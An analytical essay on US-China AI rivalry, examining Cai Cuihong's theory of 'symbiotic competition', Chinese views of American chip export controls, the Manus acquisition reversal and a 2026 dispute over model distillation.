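Nuclear rivals can gauge each other's strength by counting warheads and the missiles, bombers and submarines that carry them, and by estimating the explosive power of each weapon. Satellites photograph launchers, and arms control treaties have let inspectors check the numbers. New START, which expired in February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each.

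Cai points out that outsiders can't reliably judge the real abilities of a rival's AI model, the amount of data behind it, how efficiently it runs or how an army might use it. Each government may then assume the worst and overreact, which gives the other a reason to do the same. She fears that a state that overestimates or underestimates an enemy's autonomous weapons might even strike first.

She borrows a distinction between three degrees of opacity. In the first, only a system's users don't understand its behaviour. In the second, expert analysts can't work out its internal mechanism either. In the third, nobody could explain the mechanism even in principle. All three concern how a system works, but a rival government mostly wants to know what it can do. American officials who obtained a Chinese model could measure how well it found software flaws without understanding how it worked. Without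 access, they would be no better informed if its Chinese owners understood it perfectly. Secrecy is therefore a more direct cause of misjudgement between states than opacity.

Opacity matters more when it limits what a government knows about its own weapons. A general who doesn't know how an autonomous system will behave in an unfamiliar situation can't promise the other side that it won't escalate.

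Some of the secrecy is deliberate. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) maps what Chinese officials, officers and academics write about the ethics of AI in war. It identifies strategic ambiguity as one of three defining principles in these writings, used to balance international cooperation against national security. A government that values such ambiguity will not be eager to let foreigners inspect its models, even if engineers find a good way to do it.

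Nuclear missiles were also hard to count at first. Around 1960 many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs gave them a way to count and showed that it had only a few. For AI, analysts can already estimate how many advanced chips a country has and watch it build data centres, but these are poor guides to what its models can do. China has far less advanced compute than the United States, yet its best models are only some months behind.

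### The fear of a closing window

Cai calls her third mechanism "mirrored fear". Americans worry that China's large market, plentiful data and speed in adopting AI will let it catch up and take over technical standards. Chinese worry that American export controls and alliances will keep their country permanently in second place. Each side thinks it has little time to act, so it takes steps that it regards as defensive and the other regards as aggressive.

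Jinghan Zeng's *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025) has detailed evidence of the Chinese side of this fear. Zeng searched CNKI, China's largest academic database, for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. He found 140, published between 1988 and 2022 and totalling more than 800,000 Chinese characters. Most of their authors were military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. Zeng reviewed all the articles and used text-analysis software to count words.

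Ninety of the 140 articles mentioned the United States, and the software counted more references to it than to all other countries combined. In these articles, America was both the standard for measuring China's progress and a model to copy. Interest was slight until 2015, then grew quickly after three American events. In late 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which Chinese analysts saw as a plan to keep America's military lead through AI. In early 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat a champion at the board game Go. Later that year the White House published a national plan for AI research. China issued its own national AI plan in July 2017, and some foreign analysts noticed how much it resembled the American one.

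Hu Xiaofeng, of the Chinese army's National Defence University, expressed the fear of a closing window most clearly. In 2016 he wrote that a backward army could catch up in mechanisation by buying new equipment, and in information technology by gradual progress. He thought AI was different. "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", he wrote, and a war might not leave enough time to do so.

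Most of the Chinese writers wanted China to act urgently. Li Hao and Du Yanbo were among the few who didn't, warning that adopting AI hastily could make the armed forces inefficient and cause confusion. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* acknowledges that people who write about military AI tend to believe in it. Many also work for military institutes and defence companies, which benefit when the government spends more, though their anxiety may still be sincere. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise found that Chinese experts often cite the gap with the United States to justify faster investment in AI weapons.

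Zeng's sample ends in 2022, so it can't show how Chinese officers reacted to ChatGPT or to the later success of Chinese models. In the years it covers, American commentators were announcing that China had already won the AI race, while Chinese military authors wrote mostly about narrowing the gap and said little about overtaking the United States. Some thought China was also behind Israel and Russia in putting AI to practical military use. At least one side must be wrong if both believe they are losing, but the belief will still lead each to speed up.

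According to Jingdong Yuan (2026), some Chinese analysts also think AI offers an advantage to whoever moves first and a chance of "overtaking on a curve". The phrase means that a country that is behind can pass the leader when technology changes, as a car can at a bend in the road. People who think this way have a reason to race even if nobody threatens them.

The actions Cai attributes to fear of a closing window of opportunity are export controls, state investment and attempts to replace foreign technology. None of this is evidence that either government wants a war. The evidence on AI so far supports a milder version of the Thucydides trap, in which the ruling power restricts trade while it still has technology its rival needs, instead of fighting while it still expects to win.

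### Civilian technology with military uses

A company can adapt software that recognises tumours or plans deliveries to recognise tanks or plan attacks, perhaps at very little cost. Cai thinks this makes AI unusually likely to produce a security dilemma, because a government can't convincingly claim that its AI industry is purely civilian. Its rival has to treat ordinary commercial progress as possible military progress. Nuclear power also has both civilian and military uses, but inspectors can track uranium, whereas an army can copy an AI model without moving anything physical.

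Cai also expects AI to make striking first more tempting. A country might use cyberattacks, electronic jamming and propaganda to cripple an enemy's command system before any fighting, so each side would fear losing its ability to respond. She quotes the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, on "AI-enabled first-move instability", and adds that AI makes it riskier not to attack. Automated decisions could also escalate a crisis faster than diplomats could calm it.

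Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, two scholars in Shanghai, describe similar dangers in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (2025). They argue that American military AI could encourage pre-emptive nuclear strikes, set off an arms race and make weapons more opaque and harder to control. They blame only the United States, which they accuse of letting AI spread from conventional weapons into nuclear ones to preserve its hegemony. They recommend international rules and more cooperation, but they also want China to greatly strengthen its ability to fight with AI. As in any security dilemma, an American reader could take that last recommendation as a reason to build more military AI. Qi writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026) that both governments already see AI as a key factor in the future military balance.

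### How control of data became a threat

A spiral of this kind can begin with a government's rules for its own citizens. In *Data Flows Meet Great Power Politics*, Ziyuan Wang (2025) studied how China and the United States came to separate their digital systems. The paper draws on laws, speeches, official plans, intelligence assessments and the memoirs of John Bolton, Donald Trump's former national security adviser.

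Wang's explanation centres on subversion, meaning hostile action inside another country to weaken it or change its policy. The data that lets a company tailor advertisements can also help a foreign government tailor propaganda. Stolen personnel files can show which officials are open to bribery or blackmail. Attackers can hide their identities, and complex computer systems always have flaws, so attack tends to be easier than defence. A government that fears subversion will want more control over data and the companies that hold it. But once it has that control, other countries will see those companies as possible tools of the state.

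In Wang's account, China's leaders already feared Western ideas, and Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance deepened that fear. In February 2014 they set up a central body to oversee cybersecurity. A later law required operators of critical systems to store important data in China. From 2016 the authorities promoted "special management shares", small stakes of at least 1 per cent that would give government agencies seats on company boards and the right to review media content. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had accepted such a stake by 2021.

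Americans were also becoming more fearful. Hackers stole the personal data of millions of federal employees in 2014 and 2015, and Russia interfered in the 2016 presidential election. Trump's advisers then began to see Chinese control of data as preparation for subversion. Washington restricted the telecommunications company Huawei in May 2019 and launched the Clean Network programme in August 2020 to keep Chinese companies out of American digital infrastructure. Beijing took these steps as proof of hostility and put more effort into its own systems, including a digital currency and payment links with Russia.

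Wang uses the Obama years to test the idea that the two countries were always bound to fight for technological supremacy. They had serious cyber disputes then too. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with stealing commercial data, but in September 2015 the two governments reached an agreement on cyber behaviour, and Chinese attacks fell sharply. Neither government tried to separate its country's technology from the other's. Wang thinks this changed only when Americans began to fear subversion.

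The timing fits, but much else changed between 2015 and 2018. China grew stronger, and the United States elected a president who wanted a trade fight. A single case can't show which change mattered most. The evidence for Beijing's defensive motives also comes partly from Xi's speeches, and Wang concedes that China will probably keep exploiting the open internet while defending each state's right to control its own part of it. The study is mainly about data and blockchain, and AI plays only a minor role in it.

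Even so, Wang's study raises a serious problem for Cai, who relies on connections between the two countries to keep the peace. In this case, similar connections frightened both countries. Each worried about what the other could do through shared networks, apps and suppliers, and cut some of those links to feel safer.

### What holds the rivals back

The first restraint Cai identifies is economic. No country can make advanced AI alone. American chip designers rely on Asian factories and on foreign machines and materials. China refines rare earths, tests and packages chips, and has a huge market that American companies don't want to lose. Cai therefore calls technological separation "structural mutual harm" and thinks governments have to weigh that harm before risking a conflict. She cites the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise it. The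 commission warned that a complete break with China could deprive American universities and companies of scarce talent, efficient supply chains, markets and capital. But it also recommended targeted separation in critical fields, which supports her account of the rivalry as well.

Cai's second restraint is shared danger. Faked videos, contaminated training data and attacks on power grids can cross borders, and a government can't protect itself from an uncontrollable AI system just by winning the race. Her example of the resulting cooperation is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which China, the United States and other governments agreed to work together on the risks of the most advanced AI. She thinks they signed because a loss of control could harm them all, not because they trusted each other.

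She adds that AI safety can work in the opposite way to an arms race. More Chinese missiles make the United States less safe, but if China tests its models more thoroughly and makes them easier to control, the United States may be safer too, because an accident becomes less likely. This is one of her better arguments, but it doesn't apply to all safety work. Commanders are more willing to use a drone that reliably follows orders, so better control could also make a weapon more threatening.

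Her third restraint is the technical community. Researchers in both countries share code and models on the American-owned websites GitHub and Hugging Face, attend the same conferences and use the same tests. Each side can therefore see much of what the other is doing, and Cai expects this to replace some fear with facts. These contacts may also keep an informal channel open when official ones close. Yet engineers who collaborate on public software can't tell their governments much about secret military projects, which are likely to cause the most alarm. The leading American companies also keep their best models closed.

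Cai recognises some of these limits. She writes that one country's precautions can look to the other like a bid for advantage, and that American export controls push China towards self-reliance, which makes Americans more anxious. She also expects nationalism to spread to the technical community, where a dispute over who manages an open-source project could become a contest between countries.

### What "symbiotic competition" means

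Cai calls the resulting relationship "symbiotic competition". The rivals still compete hard, but both need their shared system to stay stable, which limits how far they can go. She compares it to a contest within one ecosystem rather than between two.

She notes that *The Economist* used a similar phrase for Chinese and American finance in a 2008 review of a book by the historian Niall Ferguson. The precedent is discouraging, because the two countries were in a trade war ten years later despite their real financial ties.

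The term also owes something to the Chinese symbiosis school. Lu, Ren and colleagues, in *Forum* (2024), list early works by Jin Yingzhong and Su Changhe from 2011 and 2013 among the school's main texts, and Cai cites a later article by each of them. Xiong and colleagues explain that the school's members call cooperation between unlike states "heterogeneous symbiosis" and compare it to an orchestra that needs different instruments. They contrast it with "homogeneous symbiosis", which depends on states being alike. The school has a larger aim than Cai does, because it describes an order that states should build, while she mostly describes constraints that she believes already exist.

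Cai's economic restraint fits the orchestra comparison well, since the countries in the chip supply chain depend on one another for different things. Her technical community fits less well, because Chinese and American programmers can work together by using the same code, methods and professional language, which is closer to the homogeneous symbiosis that the school distrusts. Her remaining restraint, shared danger, doesn't depend on difference either. Cai has adopted the school's vocabulary and its interest in mutual dependence, but two of her three restraints would work equally well among similar states.

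The British theorist Barry Buzan, writing in the 2024 forum, doubts that symbiosis theory needs Chinese roots, because it has so much in common with Western ideas about coexistence. In Cai's version, the account of economic power draws on the American scholars Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, whose best-known idea poses a problem for her argument.

### When dependence becomes a weapon

Farrell and Newman call it "weaponized interdependence" when a country that controls an essential point in a global network uses it to spy on others or cut them off. Cai accepts this idea, saying in an April 2026 interview that control of chokepoints in supply chains can become geopolitical leverage (reported in Wu 2026, *AI and New Geopolitics*). Her work therefore presents the same supply chains as both a restraint and a weapon.

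Mutual dependence in AI trade is a good restraint when it is roughly equal. If a complete break would cost the United States and China 40 each, neither could easily threaten the other with one. Suppose instead that it would cost the United States 10 and China 40. Both would still rather avoid a break, but Washington could threaten one much more credibly and use the threat to demand concessions. Lopsided dependence therefore gives the stronger side a reason to exploit it and the weaker side a reason to escape it.

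Cai's first recommendation is that China develop chips and models it controls, so that it depends less on others. Suppose this lowers China's loss from a break to 15. China would be harder to bully, but it would also have less economic reason for restraint. This shift has already begun. Huawei introduced its Ascend AI processors in 2018, and after Washington restricted Huawei's supplies the following year, Chinese companies increasingly used Ascend chips in place of American ones. Cai's advice is sensible for China, but her theory will apply less as China succeeds in following it.

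Dependence on trade restrains a government that expects supplies to continue, but if it expects to lose them, dependence can create the closing window that Cai fears. In 1941 Japan bought most of its oil from the United States. Once Washington cut off the oil, Japan's leaders knew that their navy would grow weaker every month, and they decided to fight while they still had fuel. Losing access to chips is less urgent than losing oil, because a country can go on using the chips it has, but the logic is similar.

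Cai's restraints also work better against some dangers than others. The cost of a broken supply chain should discourage a government that is calmly considering a war. It does much less to stop two automated defence systems from escalating a clash at sea within minutes, or a commander from misreading a cyberattack. The aggravating mechanisms she describes mostly involve haste, fear and bad information, while her economic restraint depends on leaders having time to weigh the costs. Shared testing standards and contacts between experts would be more useful against accidents, but these ties are currently weaker than the economic ones.

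### A strong Chinese open model

In Cai's argument, the release of a powerful Chinese model with open weights, such as DeepSeek's, triggers some mechanisms that sharpen the Thucydides trap and others that soften it. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, describes how ChatGPT first alarmed China, where people feared losing the technological competition and saw a threat to the Party's ideology and rule. China responded by regulating generative AI while developing its own. DeepSeek's success then alarmed the United States, and the race intensified.

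Officials in Washington might take such a model's high scores as a sign that China is catching up faster than they expected, leaving them less time to use their lead. They can't tell whether the company or the Chinese army has a better model that hasn't been released. They also know that anyone can adapt the published model for cyberattacks or drones. They may respond by tightening restrictions on chips, which Beijing will see as an attempt to keep China permanently in second place. Even if the company released the model only to attract customers, all four of Cai's aggravating mechanisms are at work.

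Because the weights are open, American researchers can also download the model and test how well it writes malicious code. The results give American officials only a lower bound on China's capabilities, but they may calm people who had imagined something worse. Neither government can recall the model, so both have to worry about criminals using it. This gives them a common interest in agreeing on tests that companies should run before a release.

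With open models, the economic restraint is weaker than Cai's theory suggests. An American company that builds a product on an open Chinese model would lose money if Washington banned the model, so it has a reason to object. But once the company has downloaded the model, it no longer needs the Chinese supplier. Open models therefore strengthen one of Cai's restraints, the ties between researchers, while weakening another, the two countries' economic dependence on each other.

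If the Chinese company kept its next model closed and sold access over the internet, foreign customers would depend on the company, which would strengthen the commercial tie. But outside researchers could no longer examine the weights, and Washington would know less about China's abilities. Judging by Wang's study, customers might also fear that the company could cut them off or collect their data.

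A strong open model probably speeds up the technological race, but it is much less clear that it brings war closer, because the most likely response is another round of restrictions and investment. Zeng's account fits this, since DeepSeek led to more anxiety and competition, not a military confrontation.

### Evidence that would count against Cai

Cai lists forces that could worsen the rivalry and forces that could restrain it but never measures them, so she can't show that the restraints are stronger. This also makes her theory hard to refute, because she can attribute better relations to the shared system and worse relations to the aggravating mechanisms. Continued peace wouldn't prove her right either, because nuclear weapons, rather than supply chains or programmers, could be the reason for it.

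Her separate claims are easier to test.

| Cai's claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Separation would badly hurt both countries | They separate their chips and models, and neither suffers much |
| Shared dangers force a minimum of cooperation | After a serious AI accident, each government hides what it knows from the other |
| Technical communities reduce fear | Officials misjudge the rival just as badly in fields with much joint research as in fields with little |
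| The shared system limits how far rivalry can go | Military clashes become more frequent and serious while the ties remain strong |

A fair test of Cai's claim would follow the ties between the two countries' AI industries over time. If Cai is right, confrontations should become more dangerous as those industries separate, after allowing for changes of leader and disputes such as Taiwan. If the danger stays the same, something other than those ties was keeping the peace. If it falls, Wang's study offers one possible explanation, that the two governments feel safer when their systems are less connected.

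## Chinese assessments of American technology containment

American export controls account for much of the separation between the two countries' AI industries. Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to foreign organisations on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. Another rule covers goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so Washington can stop a Taiwanese company from making chips for Huawei. Since October 2022, further rules have restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making machines to any buyer in China. *Trends in US Export Control Policy on Critical and Emerging Technologies* (Han Wenyan and Xiong Yonglan, 2024) describes such measures as complementary tools and as part of an all-round containment of Chinese science and technology.

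Most Chinese scholars who write about American technology controls call them containment or something harsher. They agree much less about what Washington hopes to achieve and whether the controls are working.

### Prevention, pre-emption and ordinary competition

In preventive containment, a state restricts its rival by means short of war, without waiting for a hostile act, because it fears the rival will be stronger later. Preventive war has the same motive: a government fights now, though no attack is near, because it expects to be weaker later. A government pre-empts when it strikes first because it believes an enemy is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. In ordinary competition, a state tries to do better itself, for instance by subsidizing domestic chip factories, and leaves its rival free to do the same.

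Cai Cuihong and her Fudan colleague Wang Biye find both ordinary competition and containment in American policy. In *The "War-like" Strategy of US Technology Competition with China* (2025), they count tax breaks, research funding and training as "defensive" strategies and say the "offensive" ones borrow from four traditional methods of warfare: attrition, denial, punishment and risk. They describe the motive as preventive, with Washington trying to widen a quickly shrinking gap between the two countries because Americans fear losing their hegemony.

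In *US Chip Suppression of China from a Geotechnology Perspective*, Zhao Minghao (2023), also at Fudan, similarly writes that Washington combines "internal balancing" with "external balancing". It builds up its own chip industry, tightens export controls and investment screening, and leads a "chip alliance" with friendly countries. He thinks Washington aims to put China further behind and hold back its industry.

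"Preventive containment" would be *yufangxing ezhi* in Chinese. *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, a long article by Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue (2025), both of Tongji University, does not use the phrase. They write of containment (*ezhi*) and blockade (*fengsuo*), while Zhao prefers *eya*, which combines containing with suppressing. The English phrase is best read as an outsider's summary. It fits the motive these scholars describe but softens their tone, because calling the policy "preventive" gives a reason for it that an American official might accept, whereas "blockade" is a term of condemnation.

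The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Re-Balancing the Strategy of Tech Containment* (2024) argues that the United States has limited time to act and should widen export controls to slow Chinese innovation while rebuilding its own industries.

Cai Cuihong makes a similar argument about prevention in the August 2026 interview with Guancha, but applies it more to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies than to the Commerce Department. She says the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies focus on unlikely but very damaging dangers, so they tend to consider restrictions "in advance", even on technologies with great commercial value. The Commerce Department, she says, also has to worry about American companies losing their markets.

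### When acting early pays

The political scientists James Fearon (*Rationalist Explanations for War*, 1995) and Robert Powell (*War as a Commitment Problem*, 2006) explained why a declining state might fight even though both sides would be better off with a bargain. A rising state can promise not to demand more once it is stronger, but nobody can hold it to that promise. The declining state therefore acts early if the bargaining power it expects to lose by waiting outweighs the harm it expects from acting now.

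Fearon and Powell were writing about war, but by the same reasoning, export controls make sense in response to much smaller shifts of power because they do far less harm to the state imposing them. Nuclear weapons make a preventive war against China almost unthinkable but add little to the risk of refusing to sell it chips.

Invented numbers can illustrate the calculation. Let bargaining power be the share, out of 100, that the leading state can expect to get in its disputes with a rival. That share is 70 today and will fall to 50 in ten years if the state does nothing. With controls, it would fall only to 62, but lost sales, retaliation and quarrels with allies would cause losses equivalent to 8 points. The 12 points gained over doing nothing exceed those losses, so acting early is worthwhile.

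Chinese critics reply that restrictions make China more self-reliant. In *Expanding the Boundaries of AI Together through Healthy Competition*, Lü Benfu (2025), vice-president of a Chinese society for the study of innovation strategy, wrote that the blockade had sped up the completion of China's own technological system. In the example, greater self-reliance would reduce the leader's gain from controls and might turn it into a loss.

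| Case (all numbers invented) | Leader's share in ten years | Gain from controls | Cost of controls | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Controls slow the rival | 62 | 12 | 8 | +4 |
| The rival's own industry makes up much of the difference | 55 | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| The rival ends up stronger than it would have been without controls | 46 | −4 | 8 | −12 |

In this example, the policy fails if self-reliance offsets more than 4 of the 12 points, so the critics don't have to prove that controls made China stronger.

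Whether controls benefit the leader also depends on the period considered. Cai Cuihong told Guancha that pressure would probably raise China's costs in the short term, encourage substitutes in the medium term and perhaps reshape the industry in the long term. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that controls bring the leader gains of 12 and losses of 4 over five years, and that the backlash brings losses of 12 over the following five. If both periods count equally, the net result is a loss of 4. A government that gives the later losses half as much weight sees a net gain of 2. People who expect AI to settle the contest within a few years can therefore reasonably support controls that someone with a longer view would reject.

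### From staying ahead to locking in the gap

Lu and Cai Yue compare American AI policy across three presidential terms. In Donald Trump's first term, the government promised to double research spending, started work on standards and training, and addressed the protection of technology in fairly general terms. Joe Biden combined rules on safety and civil rights with strict controls on chips and models. In his second term, Trump has cut regulation, backed the Stargate computing project and sought to dominate world markets, while tightening controls on China.

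Lu and Cai Yue conclude that Washington's aim has moved from "staying ahead" to "locking in the gap". In their account, Washington was content with a lead while American models were a generation better. Once Chinese models performed about as well, it no longer felt safe with a relative lead and tried to build barriers that China could not cross. This is close to Fearon's reasoning, although they do not cite him. They also attribute Trump's policy partly to domestic causes, including uncertainty about whether huge AI investments will pay off and the influence of technology investors who dislike regulation.

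The aim probably changed earlier than the article says. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. The article also contains mistakes that exaggerate the break between Biden and Trump. It attributes the February 2024 tightening of "Buy American" rules to Trump, although Biden was president then, and it presents a Pentagon plan as dating from 2025, although its own footnote dates the plan to March 2022.

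In their view, the means of containment have grown from a "small yard" with a high fence into a "large yard" with deep walls. They count 3,163 organisations of all nationalities on the Entity List in September 2025. That month, Washington extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one, but in November 2025 it suspended the extension for a year as part of a trade truce.

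In April 2025 the United States effectively banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips. It allowed them again that summer, on condition that the companies hand over about 15 per cent of the revenue. Lu and Cai Yue see even the resumed sales as pressure on China, because American chips would take customers from Huawei.

Washington relaxed its rules further in January 2026. *US AI Control Policy and the Risks for Companies Going Abroad*, a report published on a Shanghai government website that July, explains that American officials now consider sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case. Some chips that pass through the United States on their way elsewhere face a 25 per cent tariff, and the newest generations remain off limits. The report calls this "controlled access". Since China can buy older chips but not the best, this policy fits "locking in the gap" quite well, and much better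 than it fits the article's description of an all-round blockade.

The report also warns Chinese companies not to rebuild their plans around the H200. A licence doesn't guarantee delivery, and a company that receives chips still can't be sure of getting more. Partial access can therefore encourage self-reliance too, because it is risky to base long-term plans on a supplier that might soon stop selling.

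Cai Cuihong puts more stress on continuity. In her account, the first Trump, Biden and second Trump administrations all treated China as America's most important competitor in AI, but their policies differed. The first Trump administration focused on who might obtain American technology, and acted against particular companies such as Huawei. The Biden administration focused on what sets the upper limit on China's AI, so it targeted the whole process of making it, from chip design to the fast memory that supplies AI chips with data. The second Trump administration also wants other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards. Cai's account more easily explains the January 2026 change, because a government that wants the world to use American technology has some reason to sell it to China.

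In the Hong Kong conversation reported by The Star, Wang Jisi also said that Trump's approach to China had more in common with those of Biden and Barack Obama than many people assumed. He said that Trump's new National Security Strategy used less hostile language but that American policy was still, in essence, geopolitical and geoeconomic containment. Wang was talking about Taiwan and economic pressure in general, so his judgement is weak evidence about the purpose of any particular chip rule. He put the chance of a military conflict between the two countries within ten years at 30 per cent, which suggests that he does not take it for granted that containment will stay peaceful.

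Cai's tone depends on the outlet. In an article for the Party journal *Qiushi*, translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony*, she says export controls constantly delay countries that are trying to catch up, and she treats American companies and the American state as almost one actor. In the interview, she describes quarrels between them over chip exports, regulation and legal liability. The interview is the better guide to how American policy is made. The translator of the *Qiushi* article observes that it gives Party readers a justification for spending money on Chinese substitutes.

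### The American case

American officials defend chip controls mainly on national security grounds, because they don't want to supply the Chinese army. Defense Priorities' *China AI military use spurs latest U.S. chip export controls, analysts say* (2024) reports that analysts linked the December 2024 controls to China's military use of AI.

The security argument for chip controls doesn't require any wish to keep China poor or backward. Because armies can use civilian chips, a rule that keeps the best chips from the Chinese army must also keep them from many Chinese companies. A Chinese scholar can therefore honestly describe the rule's effect as containment, even if an American official is being honest in calling it self-defence.

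The military argument explains a narrow set of controls better than a broad one. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, argues that rules meant for a few critical technologies have gradually spread over large parts of the chip and computing industries. In *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook*, American Compass urges Washington to go further and ban all sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, openly citing economic competitiveness as well as security. Chinese scholars who think American policy reflects more than military caution have good evidence.

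The Chinese assessments are weaker where they describe a single American strategy. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes a three-way standoff between Congress, the White House and the chip industry. Cai notes that Nvidia wants to keep selling lower-performance chips, while Anthropic supports strict controls. Nvidia argues, much as the Chinese scholars do, that a ban will speed up the development of China's own chip industry. Nvidia would also earn money from the sales, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

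### The Manus case

China also restricts technology. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users. The Takshashila Institution's *China, Meta, Manus, and the new shape of high-tech geopolitics* (2026) reports that the founders started the company in Beijing in 2022 and moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore in 2025, and that Meta bought it that December for $2 billion. In March 2026 Chinese authorities barred two of the founders from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it.

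The Manus case was the first in which China publicly used its security review of foreign investment to reverse an international AI deal, as Morgan Lewis points out in *The Manus Decision* (2026). The commerce ministry and the competition regulator also examined the transaction. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, tried to reassure other companies in *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, whose full title adds that the decision does not prohibit AI companies from going abroad.

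Beijing's decision to stop the sale to Meta was at least partly preventive, by the same definition that makes American chip controls preventive. Beijing evidently feared what it would lose if a talented team and its technology passed to an American company that had not attacked China. The cases differ in scale, since China stopped the sale of one company with Chinese origins, while American rules cover whole classes of chips, including some made abroad. But Chinese scholars can't easily argue that security reviews of commercial technology are wrong in principle while their own government uses them.

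The US government hardly protested. Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* suggests that American officials were also uneasy about the deal, and notes that members of Congress had already moved to stop Americans from investing directly in Chinese AI companies. In this case, the two governments' fears led to the same result, and the companies lost the connection they wanted.

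In *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition*, Zhao Minghao (2026) proposes treating basic research, commercial applications and sensitive military uses as separate domains. The Manus case, which Zhao does not mention, shows how difficult that would be. Most people would class Manus, an office assistant, as a commercial application, yet Beijing subjected its sale to a security review.

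Manus resumed independent operation on 1 September. In October its parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million, mostly from investors with Chinese ties, including Tencent, as Ifeng reported in *Manus's Parent Company Announces More Than $500 Million in Funding* (2026). The authorities have lifted the exit ban on its founder, Xiao Hong, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus Raises $500 Million after Takeover Turmoil* (2026). The company is hiring in Beijing and working with Chinese model developers. Separation has strengthened its ties to China's AI industry, as the self-reliance argument predicts. But Ifeng adds that competitors crowded into the Chinese market while Manus was away.

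### The 2026 dispute over distillation

Distillation means training an AI model to imitate the answers that another, usually stronger model gives to a large number of questions. This can save a developer a lot of research and computing, although the training still requires chips.

In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accused the companies of using intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get round American companies' ban on customers in China. They also accused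 Moonshot of using a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model that many Chinese commentators took as proof that controls had failed.

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique. They object to its scale, the breach of American companies' terms of use and the methods used to hide it. They recommend that American companies share intelligence and slightly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful.

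Parts of the advisory's timeline conflict with the models' release dates. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September 2025. DeepSeek published the original R1 in January 2025, before most of the American models on the list existed. Later updates to R1 could explain some of these conflicts, but not the Sonnet 4.5 entry. These errors weaken the detailed case against DeepSeek more than the general claim about six companies.

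Almost a year earlier, Lu and Cai Yue had instead attributed DeepSeek's progress to getting the most out of limited computing power, and said R1 cost about a twentieth as much to train as OpenAI's GPT-4. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained through distillation. Both explanations could be partly right, since a company can train its models efficiently and still copy from others.

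Cai Cuihong gave her interview a month before the advisory and did not address the charge directly, but she said Chinese companies needed better licensing and records of where their technology came from for foreign customers to trust their open models. Such records could also help an innocent company clear itself.

The dispute complicates both governments' accounts of chip controls. If Chinese companies copied much of their models' ability from American ones, Kimi K3 is weaker evidence of Chinese self-reliance, but Washington also can't keep China far behind by restricting chips alone. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, expected the gap between the two countries to widen. But years ago, in CNAS's *AI: How far is China behind the West?*, he warned that anyone with access to a trained model would not need the advanced chips, and that export controls might then become ineffective.

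### Whether allies will keep helping

The United States can't enforce its controls alone, because Dutch and Japanese companies make essential chip-making machines and South Korean companies make much of the fast memory. If they sold China what American companies are barred from selling, the controls would achieve less at nearly the same cost. In 2023, Zhao listed disagreements with allies among the limits on American policy.

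In the January 2026 summary that Jia presents, Yan Xuetong forecasts that by 2035 Japan, India and Britain will be less willing to take the initiative in joining American containment of China. He thinks American allies worked hard to contain China after 2022 because Beijing did not condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He expects them to be tired of the war by then and to sell much more to China.

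Yan gives his most detailed reasons for Japan. He expects Tokyo to want protection against sudden reversals when American presidents change. He also expects Japan's economy to fall behind India's, so Washington may treat Japan as a less important follower, which the Japanese will resent. He recalls that in the 1970s the United States began cooperating with China without consulting Japan, which left Japanese diplomats with a lasting distrust.

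Chip controls might survive even if Yan is right. He is writing about containment in general, and of the three countries, only Japan is a major producer of chip-making equipment. Britain and India could lose interest in containment without weakening the controls much, but the Netherlands, which he doesn't discuss, could weaken them greatly. A Japanese government might also avoid a quarrel over Taiwan and still keep its equipment out of China. Yan's earlier mistakes about which side East Asian states would take are another reason for caution.

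### Whether the controls have slowed China

Cai told Guancha that years of restrictions had failed to stop Chinese models from approaching the frontier. That is true, and it counts against Scharre's forecast of a widening gap. But the controls could have slowed China without preventing it from catching up. To know whether they did, one would have to know how good Chinese models would be if the country's companies had been free to buy any chip they wanted.

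DeepSeek offers a rare case of a visible delay. In *Dynamic Precision Export Control*, Jianli Yang argues that American export rules and a shortage of supplies slowed the company's work on R2, the planned successor to R1, and that Beijing worsened the delay by steering companies towards Huawei's processors. This is an opinion article about a single model, so it can't show how large the effect was across the industry. It does suggest that self-reliance can slow China down at first, as Cai also expects.

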